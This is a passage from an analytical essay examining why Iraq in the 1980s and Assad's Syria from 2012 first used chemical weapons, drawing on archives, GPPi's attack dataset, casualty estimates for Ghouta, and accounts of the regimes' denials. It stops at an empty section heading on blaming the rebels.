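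Haj Umran is a border town in the Kurdish mountains, far from Basra and Baghdad. Losing it would have embarrassed Saddam and helped the Kurdish rebels, but would hardly have brought down his government. Iran launched another offensive in the north in October, and again accused Iraq of using chemical weapons to stop it. Iraq therefore made its first well-documented mustard attacks in response to Iranian offensives on a secondary front, a year after it had held off the assaults on Basra.

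Iraq's use of tabun fits the desperation thesis better. In February 1984 Iraq's military expected a major Iranian attack and publicly warned that "for every harmful insect there is an insecticide capable of annihilating it". Iran could understand the threat, but Iraq could deny having mentioned gas. The warning also described Iranian soldiers as vermin, and a norm against gassing people has less force for someone who talks about the enemy that way. Such language was familiar in Baghdad. Woods and colleagues note that Saddam had reissued a book by his uncle whose title named Persians, Jews and flies as three things God should not have created.

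The attack came later that month, through the Hawizeh marshes north of Basra. Hamdani explained that the Iranians had better infantry and were advancing along water channels and lakes, where Iraq could not use its tanks. The air force responded with chemical weapons. UN specialists visited Iran from 13 to 19 March and examined patients with injuries typical of mustard. Tests on Iraqi bombs identified mustard and tabun, the first nerve agent any army had used in battle.

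It is hard to tell how much the gas achieved. Iran failed to reach Basra but captured Majnun Island, in the marshes. Hamdani said that most of the Iranian prisoners his side questioned thought the gas had been ineffective. But FAS reports that nerve agent killed about 5,500 Iranians between March 1984 and March 1985, and that mustard reportedly killed 16,000 between August 1983 and February 1986. FAS also estimates total casualties from Iraqi chemical weapons at about 10,000 by July 1986. These figures contradict each other, because deaths can't exceed casualties. 16,000 deaths would also be very high for mustard, which kills only a small share of the people it injures.

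### Were there earlier attacks?

Iran dates the first Iraqi chemical attack to January 1981. If that is correct, fear of overthrow did not motivate Iraq's first use of gas. The attack came while Iraq was occupying Iranian land, five months before it launched Project 922 and more than a year before its survival was in doubt.

Some evidence is consistent with Iran's date of January 1981. Iraq told UN inspectors that it had used more than 101,000 chemical munitions between 1981 and 1988, and Asadzade describes sporadic and experimental use in the first two years of the war. But Iraq's figure is a total for the whole period, so it doesn't show that Iraq used any that month.

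The main reason for doubt is that Iran took so long to complain. In a letter to the UN, the Iranian diplomat Fadaifard (2002) stated that Iran first informed the secretary-general of Iraqi chemical attacks on 3 November 1983, almost three years after the date Iran now gives for the first one. But Iran had few allies at the UN and may have expected no help from it, and Battle notes that Iran was already reporting chemical attacks by September 1982. The delay is therefore only weak evidence against a small attack, but it is stronger evidence against large ones, which would have sent many injured soldiers to Iranian hospitals.

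Iraq's limited supply of chemical agents supports the same conclusion. In January 1981 it had only what the Chemical Corps had made since 1979 in its expanded laboratories, supposedly for testing protective equipment. Any attack that month was probably a trial with a handful of munitions, or involved tear gas that the victims mistook for something worse. Even a trial would mean that Iraqi commanders were willing to break the norm when little was at stake, but it would not explain why they later used gas in large quantities.

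The American cable's report of lethal use in October 1982 is harder to dismiss. If it is right, the first lethal attack came about two months after the assaults on Basra ended, which fits the desperation thesis much better than a first attack in the summer of 1983. The same cable is more cautious about the attacks of July and August 1983, describing them only as reported. But the other accounts that distinguish between the agents date mustard use to 1983, so lethal use in October 1982 is best treated as possible but unproven.

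### Who decided, and what they feared

General Abid al-Kabi, who commanded the navy and attended between 50 and 60 meetings with Saddam, described him as the only decision maker and said that even his closest associates merely carried out his decisions. Decisions about gas seem to have been made slightly differently. Hamdani said that the order to use gas came from someone between the corps commander and the army's chief of staff, "with Saddam's full knowledge". The UN inspectors found that Iraq had no special chemical units. Ordinary combat units received the munitions under special directives, probably issued in the president's name. Most likely, Saddam set the policy and senior commanders decided when to use gas.

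The generals are poor witnesses on this subject. General Alwan al-Abousi insisted that the air force had never dropped chemical weapons, even when interviewers showed him Iraqi documents showing that it had. Makki claimed to have no first-hand knowledge. Woods and colleagues suspect that the officers feared prosecution rather than that they had forgotten. Some may really not have known, because Iraq kept the programme secret from much of its army. Hamdani heard about it only in 1984, from friends, which may be why he remembered the marshes as the first use. Nizar al-Khazraji, a former army chief of staff who later joined the opposition, also thought Iraq first used gas in 1984. Contrary to his government's official story, he believed Iraq had used it before Iran did.

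Two Iraqi documents from 1983 are more useful than these memories. One is the transcript of a meeting on 11 May between Saddam, his chief of staff, his air force commander and several other officers, published as the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and various Iraqi Military Leaders* (1983). The English translation doesn't mention chemical weapons. This is weak evidence that the leaders were not planning to use any, since parts of the text are illegible or missing and the subject was highly secret. But the transcript gives a good idea of their mood about two months before the mustard attacks near Haj Umran.

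They were confident, having beaten back a large Iranian offensive a month earlier, which Saddam called a blessing from God. He thought the army could now spare enough strength for a campaign against the Kurdish insurgents. Iraq had started the war with 23,000 Grad rockets and now had 134,000. When the air force commander mentioned an offer of 5,000 cluster bombs for $30 million, he added that Iraq did not desperately need them, and Saddam put off the purchase.

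Iraq's main shortage was soldiers. One corps commander had asked for 11 more brigades, and the chief of staff, who had no reserve, had found him two by taking them from another corps. Saddam was reluctant even to form new tank battalions, because the Egyptian workers who kept the economy running were leaving and he needed Iraqis to replace them. Whether or not it expects to fall, a government this short of soldiers has an obvious use for a weapon that stops massed infantry with few losses on its own side.

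The transcript also shows how little Saddam cared about killing civilians. He wanted a missile fired at the Iranian city of Dezful at night, because more people would be there. He told the officers that 600 people captured in an operation in Iraq's own marshes had been executed the day before, in front of villagers brought to watch. Nothing in the transcript suggests he would have found gas unthinkable, although many governments have killed civilians with missiles and still objected to gas. He was somewhat more careful about foreign opinion. When the air force commander suggested keeping quiet about a strike on Iranian oil wells because it would displease Gulf rulers, Saddam agreed that the announcement should mention only unspecified targets in the Gulf.

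The second document is a directive of 4 December 1983 from the General Command of the Armed Forces to the Chemical Corps, quoted in the Kurdish National Archives' *Official Document of Chemical Attack*. It orders the corps to use existing production to build up a broad strike force "when necessary", and to make large quantities of toxic agents quickly as "a sudden deterrent" against enemy forces. *Official Document of Chemical Attack* presents the directive as Saddam's direct order to use chemical weapons, but the quoted text orders preparation for large-scale use and leaves the decision to attack for later. The directive also cannot be the original authorisation, because Iraq had already been using mustard for months.

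The directive shows that by late 1983 the high command regarded chemical weapons as part of its defences and wanted many more of them. It justifies them by the military threat from Iran, as the desperation thesis predicts. But "when necessary" could mean when Basra is about to fall or whenever gas would be helpful, and the document is too short to settle which.

### Shortage or restraint?

If the desperation thesis is right, first use should follow serious setbacks. Iraq's record fits this loosely. The well-attested mustard attacks came after the defeats of 1982, but about a year after the worst of the danger had passed. Either Iraq did not have the weapons when it needed them most, or it had them and did not use them.

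The production figures suggest that Iraq was short of chemical weapons in the summer of 1982. The Survey Group reports that Iraq made 85 tons of mustard in 1981 and 1982 together, 150 tons in 1983 and about 60 tons of tabun in 1984. Iraq therefore had mustard by that summer, but it seems to have had very few munitions containing it. Iraq told the UN inspectors that it had made an unknown number of chemical weapons in 1981 and 1982, which the inspectors thought was probably small. It also declared that it had put about 230 tons of agent into munitions in 1983. By the Survey Group's figures, Iraq had made 235 tons of mustard by the end of that year. If both sets of numbers are right, nearly all of it went into munitions in 1983. The inspectors could not fully verify Iraq's declarations, because Iraq said it had destroyed many of the records.

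The timing of Iraq's tabun use also supports this explanation. Iraq used tabun in the marshes early in the same year it first made the agent in quantity. The Survey Group writes that during the war Iraq used its nerve agents as fast as it could produce them. They spoiled quickly in storage, so Iraq had little reason to save them for a worse emergency. If Iraq's leaders had been holding back on principle, we would expect them to have waited longer before using a new agent.

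The argument that Iraq showed restraint rests mainly on its caution about foreign governments. Iraq started with tear gas, which was less likely to provoke them, although it may also have been all that Iraq had ready. According to a State Department paper of November 1984, Iraq stopped using chemical weapons after an American protest in November 1983 and did not resume until February 1984. If the protest caused the pause, Saddam responded to the threat of a penalty even during a war for survival.

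Iraq may also have paused because Iran launched no major offensive between December and early February, which gave Iraq less reason to use gas. The directive of 4 December shows that Iraq was preparing to use much more gas during those months. At most, the protest seems to have persuaded Iraq to wait, and its effect ended when Iran attacked again. The State Department had warned in late November 1983 that Iraq was desperate to end the war and might use lethal gas again, particularly if Iran threatened to break through Iraqi lines.

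On balance, a shortage of gas explains most of the delay between the crisis of 1982 and the mustard attacks of 1983, so the delay counts less against the desperation thesis. Saddam may have decided to use gas in 1982, when he had good reason to expect overthrow, and then had to wait for his factories to make enough. An order from that summer would be strong evidence for this, but the known documents date from later.

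But fear of overthrow doesn't explain why Iraq used gas in 1983. By then its chance of surviving without gas, p0 in the formula, had risen, and its commanders thought they were doing well. A moderate penalty might therefore have deterred it, but Saddam had little reason to expect one. Iran had not yet taken its complaint to the UN, and the attacks near Haj Umran took place in remote mountains with few witnesses. Iraq had too few soldiers, a weapon that worked against massed infantry and no obvious penalty for using it, which would have been a sufficient motive even for a government that expected to survive.

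## Syria's first chemical attacks and the retreat of 2015

Bashar al-Assad's government already had a large stock of chemical weapons when the uprising against it began in March 2011. The White House's *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government’s Use of Chemical Weapons*, a summary of American intelligence, lists mustard, sarin and VX. A shortage of chemical weapons probably delayed Iraq, but it can't explain why Syria waited. The first recorded attack came 21 months into the uprising, in December 2012, when the regime was losing ground in much of the country.

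### An army at half strength

The regime was very short of soldiers. Kasapoğlu (2019), in *Beyond Obama's Red Lines*, puts the army at about 325,000 troops in 2011 and fewer than 180,000 in 2013. The government's attempts to call up reservists set off more desertions. Many deserters were Sunni Muslims, who make up most of the population, while the elite units that stayed loyal consisted mainly of Alawites, the Assads' minority sect. The generals saved their best troops for the most important areas. Some 30,000 of them, with help from local militias, defended about a fifth of the country, mainly the corridor from Damascus to Aleppo and the Mediterranean coast.

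*How Would Assad Use Chemical Weapons?* (White, 2012) reported that the regime lost territory, troops and combat aircraft in November 2012. Rebels overran two besieged army bases, one near Aleppo and one in the east, and their anti-aircraft fire was making air raids more dangerous. Rebels were also entrenched in Eastern Ghouta, the suburbs north and east of Damascus. *Breaking Ghouta* (Atlantic Council, 2019) reports that parts of the capital were within mortar range of the area, and that the regime had seen from the start that an attack on the city would most likely come from there.

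The rebels were fighting to remove Assad, so by the end of 2012 Syria showed all four signs of existential military pressure. Kasapoğlu adds that Assad's inner circle, unlike much of the Soviet elite, could not hope to keep its privileges under a new government, and that many of its members would probably have died. Goemans argues that leaders who expect such a fate have a reason to keep fighting a losing war.

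The regime was stronger than it looked. The core of the army never broke up, and Assad stayed in power for another twelve years with help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. But he could not have known this in December 2012.

### The steps before gas

The regime had been escalating for more than a year before it used gas. It began by shelling rebellious towns with artillery. In March 2012 the air force started bombing cities such as Homs, at first only occasionally, and in August it dropped its first barrel bombs, which are crude improvised explosives, in Aleppo province. This sequence comes from *Nowhere to Hide* (Schneider and Lütkefend, 2019), a study for the Berlin think tank Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi). The study cites Syrian records in which bombing, sieges and other indiscriminate violence caused 4% of civilian casualties in 2011 and 48% in 2012. The number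 of Syrian refugees in neighbouring countries rose from about 65,000 in April 2012 to more than 500,000 in December.

White, a former American defence intelligence officer, published his analysis on 4 December 2012, after American intelligence noticed activity at Syrian chemical sites. He expected the regime to use gas only "in extremis", but thought it was approaching that point. He predicted that it might begin with a small attack that it could blame on terrorists. Foreign governments had let each earlier escalation go largely unpunished, so Assad had probably concluded that they would do little about one more. White also listed reasons for Assad to hold back, above all that using gas would probably bring Western and Arab governments into the war and ensure the regime's fall.

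The first attack in GPPi's records came 19 days later, on 23 December, in the Homs districts of Bayada and al-Khalidiya. Little is certain about it. GPPi lists the agent only as "other" and gives the report from al-Khalidiya the lowest level of confidence it accepts.

The attack came within weeks of serious defeats, so its timing fits the desperation thesis better than anything in the Iraqi record. The location fits less well, because the army in Homs was besieging the rebels and was not about to be overrun. The regime may have been desperate about the war as a whole and still have chosen a convenient place to try a new weapon.

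It is also unclear why Assad had held back for 21 months. He may have respected the chemical weapons norm to some degree, or he may only have feared intervention, which President Barack Obama had threatened in August with his "red line" against chemical weapons. Or he may have had no use for gas while artillery and aircraft seemed to be enough. Gas was a much smaller step for officers who were already dropping barrel bombs on residential districts than it would have been in 2011.

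### How GPPi counted the attacks

Most of what we know about the pattern of Syrian gas attacks comes from GPPi's dataset. For the 2019 study behind it, Schneider and Lütkefend collected 498 reports of chemical attacks between December 2012 and April 2018, accepted 336 and dismissed the rest.

Lütkefend and Schneider (2020) explain in *Methodology* how they assigned each report one of four levels of confidence. They treat investigations by the UN and the OPCW as authoritative. Primary sources are people who treated victims or gathered evidence on the ground, such as doctors and the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue service in rebel areas. Secondary sources include news media, human rights groups and the rebels.

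| Level | What it takes |
|---|---|
| 0: unsubstantiated or dismissed | Implausible, rejected by an international investigation, or too little evidence |
| 1: credibly substantiated | One primary source, or two secondary sources or videos |
| 2: established | Two primary sources, or one primary and two secondary |
| 3: comprehensively confirmed | An authoritative finding, three primary sources, or two primary and two secondary |

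The 336 accepted attacks are spread fairly evenly over the top three levels. The researchers counted several strikes as one if their time and exact place were unclear, which keeps the total down.

GPPi attributes about 98% of the attacks to the regime and the rest to the Islamic State group. It sorted the attacks into a few patterns, mainly by type of munition, and looked in each pattern for "hinge cases" in which the UN, the OPCW or its own researchers could establish who was responsible. It then assigned the other attacks in the pattern to the same side, without establishing responsibility for each one separately. A mistake about one hinge case could therefore lead GPPi to misattribute dozens of attacks. The risk is small in the northwest and around Aleppo, where 92% of the attacks came from the air and the rebels had no aircraft. It is greater around Damascus, where nearly all the attacks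 came from the ground.

The dataset has other weaknesses, most of which GPPi acknowledges. Its researchers could not visit the sites and depended on partners who worked largely in rebel areas. Attacks that hurt nobody or took place in Islamic State territory often went unreported. Some reports may be false alarms, because ordinary bombing can also leave people struggling to breathe. Doctors and rescuers became much better at recognising gas after August 2013, so part of the apparent increase in 2014 may be an increase in reporting. For the same reason, there may have been attacks before the one in Homs, which is the first recorded.

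GPPi's *Data Portal* records that by May 2020 GPPi had raised its count to 349 of the 519 reports it reviewed, or about two thirds. According to Rudaw's *Scale of Syrian chemical weapons campaign tracked*, OPCW experts had examined 77 allegations and found definite or probable chemical weapons use in 17, less than a quarter. The OPCW looked at far fewer cases, so its 17 is a minimum, not an estimate of the total. GPPi's count is the better guide to where and when attacks took place, but readers shouldn't treat it as exact.

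### The sarin attack on Ghouta

GPPi's 2019 list has 33 attacks before the one on Ghouta, 24 of them in or around Damascus. It gives sarin as the agent in eight and no specific agent for the other 25. Western governments had noticed some of these attacks. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) counted at least 14 uses of chemical weapons by the regime before Ghouta.

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit rebel-held suburbs on both sides of Damascus. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, 2013) reported that three hospitals it supported received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve poisoning in less than three hours. UN inspectors were already in the city to investigate earlier allegations. The Jerusalem Post reports that 85% of the blood samples in the UN investigation tested positive for sarin. The UN team had no mandate to assign blame, but Human Rights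 Watch's *Syria* (2013) concluded that the evidence strongly suggested government forces were responsible.

Estimates of the dead range from under 300 to nearly 1,500. Most of the figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. toll for Syria higher than others’* and an Associated Press survey in the NZ Herald. The figure of 1,144 comes from *Syria marks 13th anniversary of Ghouta chemical massacre, renews justice pledge* (Alzuhairi, 2026), an article by Syria's state news agency.

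| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| France | At least 281 | Bodies visible in public videos |
| Britain | At least 350 | Intelligence estimate, within a week of the attack |
| MSF | 355 | Patients at three hospitals |
| Syrian Observatory for Human Rights | 502 | Deaths it could confirm |
| Syria's state news agency, 2026 | 1,144 | Figure it now uses |
| Medical office in Eastern Ghouta | At least 1,302 | Local medical records |
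| United States | 1,429 | Intelligence, medical staff, witnesses, videos and social media |
| Syrian National Coalition (opposition) | At least 1,460 | Its own count, with a list of 395 names |

The low figures are mostly minimums. The French analysts counted only the dead they could see on film, and their models were consistent with as many as 1,500 deaths. MSF's figure leaves out everyone who died at home or in another clinic. The high figures are harder to check. The United States would not explain how it reached 1,429, which the military analyst Anthony Cordesman called "absurdly over-precise". The head of the Syrian Observatory suspected the number came from an opposition group that wanted American intervention. The toll was more likely over 1,000 than a few hundred, because the lowest counts cover only some of the dead, but none of the exact figures is very reliable.

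The regime's motive is less certain than its responsibility. In his letter to the prime minister in *JIC assessment of 27 August on Reported Chemical Weapons use in Damascus*, Day wrote that the committee was highly confident about everything except why the regime had carried out so large an attack at that moment. The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* quotes the committee as seeing "no obvious political or military trigger", although the committee also had some intelligence that the regime aimed to clear rebels from strategic parts of Damascus.

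According to the American assessment, the regime had used nearly all its conventional weapons against the suburbs and still failed to clear dozens of neighbourhoods. American analysts thought frustration might have contributed to the decision to use chemical weapons. Atlantic Council's *The Regime’s Chemical Warfare Calculus*, written within days of the attack, goes further and calls the regime desperate. In June the regime had retaken the town of al-Qusayr with Hezbollah's help and seemed to believe it had turned the war around. The rebels then gained ground around Damascus and attacked the regime's home region in the northwest.

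These accounts agree that the regime was attacking and making too little progress. It was still fighting for its survival, but its position in August 2013 was probably better than in December 2012, when it had used much less gas. The Ghouta attack therefore looks more like an attempt to break a damaging deadlock than a response to imminent defeat. It also exposed Assad to foreign intervention, the one penalty that could have ended his rule. He may have thought the risk was low, since his smaller attacks had brought no military response.

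Better evidence on the motive may be coming. In June 2026 UN Geneva (2026) reported that OPCW inspectors had found undeclared weapons in Syria, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, along with extensive documentation. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that Syria's new government has given the inspectors more than 60,000 pages of documents. In July the government arrested Ahmad Habib Ali, a former colonel who allegedly managed the sarin stocks, according to Ynetnews' *Syria arrests ex-Assad chemical weapons chief over 2013 and 2017 sarin attacks* (2026). Abdulghany (2026), in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use*, urges prosecutors to bring chemical weapons charges against detainees only with evidence about a specific incident. Orders or minutes about a specific attack could also help explain why the regime attacked when it did.

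### Chlorine in Hama

After Ghouta, Syria joined the CWC and gave up its declared stockpile in a deal that averted American air strikes. Chlorine was not part of that stockpile, and it attracted less attention than sarin. The first two chlorine attacks that GPPi recorded took place on 3 and 4 April 2014 in Jobar, a rebel-held district on the eastern edge of Damascus. A week later the regime began using chlorine on a much larger scale in Hama province.

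Rebels were trying to cut the M5, the highway between Damascus and Aleppo, which would have nearly split the regime's territory in two. Over three months, government helicopters carried out at least 43 chlorine attacks on villages and small towns along the road. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the town of Kafr Zita and its surroundings had suffered at least 17, so many that residents could no longer remember the dates. One resident said the regime gassed the town every time the rebels advanced towards Hama city.

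The timing of these attacks fits the desperation thesis, because they began when the rebels threatened something the regime badly needed. But the helicopters mostly hit towns where the rebels had support rather than rebel military positions.

The attacks also continued in quieter times. GPPi lists 32 in the last four months of 2014 across six provinces, including 12 on Jobar. No single rebel offensive accounts for them. By the end of that year the regime seems to have been using chlorine routinely, so its later attacks are poor evidence of why it first broke the norm.

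### The retreat from Idlib

In March 2015 a new rebel coalition, the Army of Conquest, attacked regime positions in the northwestern province of Idlib. It captured the provincial capital in four days and the city of Jisr al-Shughour in late April. Government lines collapsed repeatedly, and by June the army had abandoned nearly the whole province. If the regime kept gas as a last resort on the battlefield, we would expect it to have used gas on the advancing rebels during this retreat.

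GPPi counted 58 chlorine attacks by government forces during the offensive. Schneider and Lütkefend measured how deep in rebel territory each target was, counting settlements rather than kilometres from the front line.

| Position of the target | Chlorine attacks |
|---|---|
| Contested by both sides | 3 |
| One settlement behind the front | 15 |
| Two settlements behind | 13 |
| Three settlements behind | 2 |
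| Four or more settlements behind | 25 |

Only about one attack in twenty hit a place that the two sides were fighting over. The average distance from the fighting grew as the defeat got worse, from 1.25 settlements in March to 3.8 in June. Villages in the Jabal Zawiya, a remote upland area, suffered at least 11 attacks. One of them, Kansafra, was hit at least four times in about six weeks, though the army was never close to recapturing it.

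In the most telling example, up to 150 government fighters held out for about a month in the hospital at Jisr al-Shughour after the city fell. Helicopters attacked the villages of Mashmshan and al-Bashiria, five and six settlements from the front, a total of seven times. GPPi lists only one chlorine attack on Jisr al-Shughour itself in that period, on 19 May. This distribution suggests that the attacks were not mainly intended to rescue the trapped men.

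The measurement has some problems. The front lines come from maps by Wikipedia contributors, and distance is counted in settlements, which are unevenly spaced. The retreat itself also caused part of the increase from 1.25 to 3.8, because a village that the regime kept attacking got further from the front as the army pulled back. Even so, the regime could have switched to targets nearer the fighting, and it mostly didn't.

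Gas is also dangerous to troops close to the target. A rebel commander near Damascus told GPPi that government forces avoided firing it where the two sides were close together because they feared the wind would blow it back. This could explain why only three attacks hit contested places. Some of the 15 attacks one settlement back may have been aimed at rebels preparing to advance. But neither explains the 25 attacks that fell four or more settlements away, where a strike would have done little to slow the rebels.

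The retreat from Idlib therefore counts against the version of the desperation thesis in which a losing army uses gas to save its positions. The attacks did become more frequent when the regime was losing, which fits a broader version of the thesis. Perhaps military pressure affected how much gas the regime used, but other factors determined where it used it.

### Three explanations of the targets

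Schneider and Lütkefend argue that the regime used gas for collective punishment. It had too few soldiers to occupy rebel areas, so it tried to make life there unbearable until people fled or stopped supporting the rebels. If this is right, gas should have fallen on towns that supported the rebels, whatever was happening at the front, and the same units should have used both gas and barrel bombs. The retreat from Idlib fits this well. Five rebel strongholds suffered a quarter of the attacks in the dataset, and both kinds of bombing followed the Tiger Forces, an elite formation, from one campaign to the next. Human Rights Watch also found that some chemical attacks hit residential areas far from the front with no obvious military target.

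It is harder to show that the punishment worked. GPPi cites two surveys of Syrian refugees. In one, people who had lost their homes to barrel bombs were less likely than others to support the opposition. In the other, up to 71% of refugees from neighbourhoods that had suffered violence would accept a compromise with the regime, compared with 35% of those from untouched areas. Both surveys concern violence in general, so they can't show that gas added anything to the effect of explosives.

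O'Brien and Stein (2018), in *The Military Logic Behind Assad's Use of Chemical Weapons*, put more weight on the usefulness of gas in combat. Syria's army had few precise weapons, and its shells and bombs often failed to harm people in tunnels or strong buildings, but gas could reach them. If they are right, attacks should have targeted well-protected defenders in places where ordinary weapons had failed. Ghouta fits this pattern closely, and Jobar, where the rebels had dug tunnels, also fits. GPPi itself reports that in later years government fighters around Damascus used chlorine rockets mainly against trenches and tunnels.

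The argument works better for sarin than for chlorine. Medical workers and rescuers in opposition areas counted only 188 deaths directly from chlorine in the period GPPi studied, though they treated more than 5,000 injured people. The argument explains the attacks on Idlib's mountain villages only if combined with O'Brien and Stein's further claim that the regime used gas to punish and terrorise civilians. GPPi agrees with that claim, but not independently, because it cites their article with approval and O'Brien commented on drafts of its study.

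Kasapoğlu argues that Syria's generals treated gas as a tactical weapon that made up for their lack of troops. Before the war, Western analysts had assumed that Syria was keeping it as a strategic last resort, to be fired on ballistic missiles. If Kasapoğlu is right, we would expect the generals to use gas early and often, especially at key points on the corridor they had chosen to defend. The first attacks did come long before any final battle for Damascus, and the attacks in Hama followed the highway. But most of Syria's people and most of the fighting were also in that corridor, so the other two explanations predict attacks in nearly the same places. Kasapoğlu also relies on GPPi's count of 336 attacks, and lists punishing civilians among the regime's aims.

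His claim that gas was not a last resort is compatible with the desperation thesis, because he traces its use to the loss of nearly half the army. Military pressure that threatens a regime's survival can lead it to use a forbidden weapon well before its final stand.

Collective punishment best explains the attacks in the northwest, and the military logic those around Damascus. The shortage of soldiers matters in all three accounts, as it did in Iraq. A government with enough reliable infantry could have stormed Eastern Ghouta or garrisoned the towns of Idlib, and would have had less reason to gas either.

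If the aim was collective punishment, gas could raise the regime's chance of survival by driving people out of rebel areas, even if it never saved a military position. But chlorine killed few people, and barrel bombs were already driving residents out, so chlorine probably added only a little to Assad's chances. Even a small penalty should deter a losing regime from using gas that barely helps it. Assad must have either overestimated how much chlorine would help him or expected almost no penalty for using it.

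## Denial, blame and the choice of less conspicuous agents

Both governments worked hard to create doubt about who had used gas, since such doubt makes a penalty less likely. They condemned chemical weapons in public, accused their enemies of using them, and denied their own attacks. Iraq kept up its denials until 1988, and Syria did so until Assad fell.

### Iraq's claim that Iran used gas first

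On 1 July 1988 Tariq Aziz, Iraq's foreign minister, admitted that Iraq had used chemical weapons but said that Iran had used them first. If Aziz was right, Iraq's reservation to the Geneva Protocol meant that it had not violated the treaty by gassing Iranian troops.

Iraq's own files don't support the claim that Iran started the chemical warfare. American forces seized the files after the 2003 invasion, and the Wilson Center's *We attacked them with chemical weapons* draws on nearly 300 pages about Iranian chemical weapons. Before April 1987, Iraqi military intelligence had recorded at least four Iranian uses of a chemical, all of them tear gas and the earliest in 1983. Iraq had probably started using tear gas in 1982. Between April 1987 and May 1988, the Iraqis recorded six Iranian attacks with mustard, one with phosgene (a lung-damaging gas used in the First World War) and one with an unidentified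 gas. By April 1987, Iraq had been using mustard for almost four years. Iraqi officers never claimed in these files that Iran had started it.

Researchers disagree about whether even the later attacks took place. According to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, no independent investigator has confirmed that Iran caused the chemical injuries among Iraqi soldiers. Iraq often gassed its own men through leaks, mishaps and changes in the wind. The military analyst Michael Eisenstadt considers the files more credible because Iraqi officers wrote them to inform their own troops and never meant to publish them. If Eisenstadt is right, the files are even stronger evidence against Aziz's account, since officers with good reason to record an Iranian first strike recorded none.

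Saddam's circle understood that Iraq could use a handful of small, recent Iranian chemical attacks to answer questions about its own much larger attacks over several years. In July 1987, during a discussion of a UN call for a ceasefire, one adviser said that "we attacked them with chemical weapons and they attacked us with chemical weapons". Saddam's deputy, Izzat Ibrahim al-Duri, offered to produce witnesses and evidence.

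After the war, Iraqi intelligence officers wrote that both sides had used gas only in a limited and harmless way, on the understanding that "desperate times call for desperate measures". If the desperation thesis is right, officials should give this kind of reason in private. But the officers gave it after the fact, and the same sentence was plainly false about the scale of Iraq's attacks, so the reason may be only an excuse.

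Iraqi officials also avoided the word "chemical" among themselves. Military papers referred to "special munitions", and the factories near Samarra operated under the name of a state pesticide company. The company name helped to conceal the programme from outsiders. The euphemisms can't have misled the officers who carried out the orders, but they would have made the papers less damaging if leaked, and may have made the orders easier to give.

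The UN secretary-general had specialists investigate every year from 1984 to 1988. In 1984 they identified the chemicals but did not name the attacker. In 1986 they concluded that Iraqi forces had used chemical weapons many times, and in 1987 they reported further Iraqi attacks, which had also injured civilians. They also examined injured Iraqi soldiers but could not establish whose gas had hurt them. Other governments therefore had an authoritative finding against Iraq more than two years before Aziz admitted any use, though the Security Council mostly addressed its appeals to both sides.

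### The American claim about Halabja

The United States unexpectedly supported Iraq's account after the gas attack on Halabja in March 1988. A week later Charles Redman, the State Department spokesman, said that Iraq appeared to have used chemical weapons but that there were "indications that Iran may also have used chemical artillery shells". In later versions of this account, Iraqi aircraft dropped mustard gas on the town, and Iranian troops mistook the fleeing Kurds for Iraqi soldiers and killed most of the victims with cyanide.

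The Trench suggests that the idea may have started as conjecture. On the day Redman spoke, the Defense Intelligence Agency circulated an update stating that most of the dead had reportedly been poisoned with a cyanide compound. The agency believed that Iraq had never used this compound and that Iran had shown an interest in it.

Some medical evidence suggested cyanide. Doctors from MSF who reached Halabja on 24 March saw patients with blue cheeks and fingernails and thought cyanide very likely. A Belgian laboratory reported a cyanide compound, along with mustard and a nerve agent, in samples from victims under treatment in the United States. But cyanide usually turns its victims reddish, and the body clears it quickly, so high levels in survivors are surprising. Severe nerve agent poisoning can produce the blue colour, and the nerve agent tabun can release cyanide as it breaks down. In April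 a second team tested six samples from Halabja and found signs of a nerve agent in three, but no cyanide in any.

It is even harder to explain how Iran could have killed thousands of people this way. It would have needed large stocks of chemical shells near the front and troops practised in using them. Iraq took more than four years after its first large attacks to integrate gas properly into its offensives, and even Iraq accused Iran of only occasional use. Survivors also recalled aircraft dropping the chemicals while families were still at home.

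Iraqi officials publicly blamed Iran for gassing Halabja, but not in their internal documents. On 11 April 1988, a military intelligence office in the region sent a telex about a video on sale that showed "the Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja". Kurdish rebels seized the telex in 1991, and Human Rights Watch published it. In the files the Wilson Center article uses, the closest match to an Iranian attack on the town is an alleged salvo of twenty mustard shells, fired at an Iraqi division two weeks after Halabja was gassed.

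Iraq was almost certainly responsible for the deaths at Halabja. The American analysts may have made an honest mistake about which chemicals each side had, although Washington was leaning towards Iraq at the time and some of their intelligence may have come from Baghdad. Iraq used the confusion to excuse the attack and potentially to justify further ones. On 29 March an Iraqi spokesman accused Iran of gassing Halabja and claimed a right to retaliate with chemical weapons against Iranian cities.

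### Why chlorine suited a government under watch

From October 2013 Syria had foreign inspectors on its territory and had promised to give up its chemical weapons. Chlorine suited this position because a government can own it legally, so a cylinder found by inspectors would not be incriminating. It also kills far fewer people than sarin, so a single chlorine attack was unlikely to shock foreign governments as much as Ghouta had.

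Chlorine attacks are also difficult to prove. Laboratories can identify sarin in blood well after an attack, as they did after Ghouta, but chlorine soon disperses or reacts to form common salts. Its victims cough and choke much like people who have breathed smoke or dust.

About nine in ten of the recorded attacks in Syria used chlorine, partly because the government had surrendered its declared stocks of other agents. But it still had some sarin, which it used at least three times in the spring of 2017, so it could have used chlorine less. It probably chose chlorine largely to avoid another crisis like the one after Ghouta. If it also wanted to drive people out of rebel areas, as GPPi argues, it needed residents to know about the gas and foreign governments to remain unsure. Chlorine has a strong, familiar smell, so residents rarely had much doubt.

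It can take a lot of work to establish who dropped even a single chlorine cylinder. The OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team, which identifies those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, published its fifth report in January 2026. OPCW (2026) concluded that a government helicopter had dropped chlorine on Kafr Zita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 people whom the team could name and dozens more. The team worked from March 2024 to December 2025, reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements, and hired nine outside experts. When the report came out, nine years had passed since the attack and Assad had been out of power for a year.

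### Blaming the rebels

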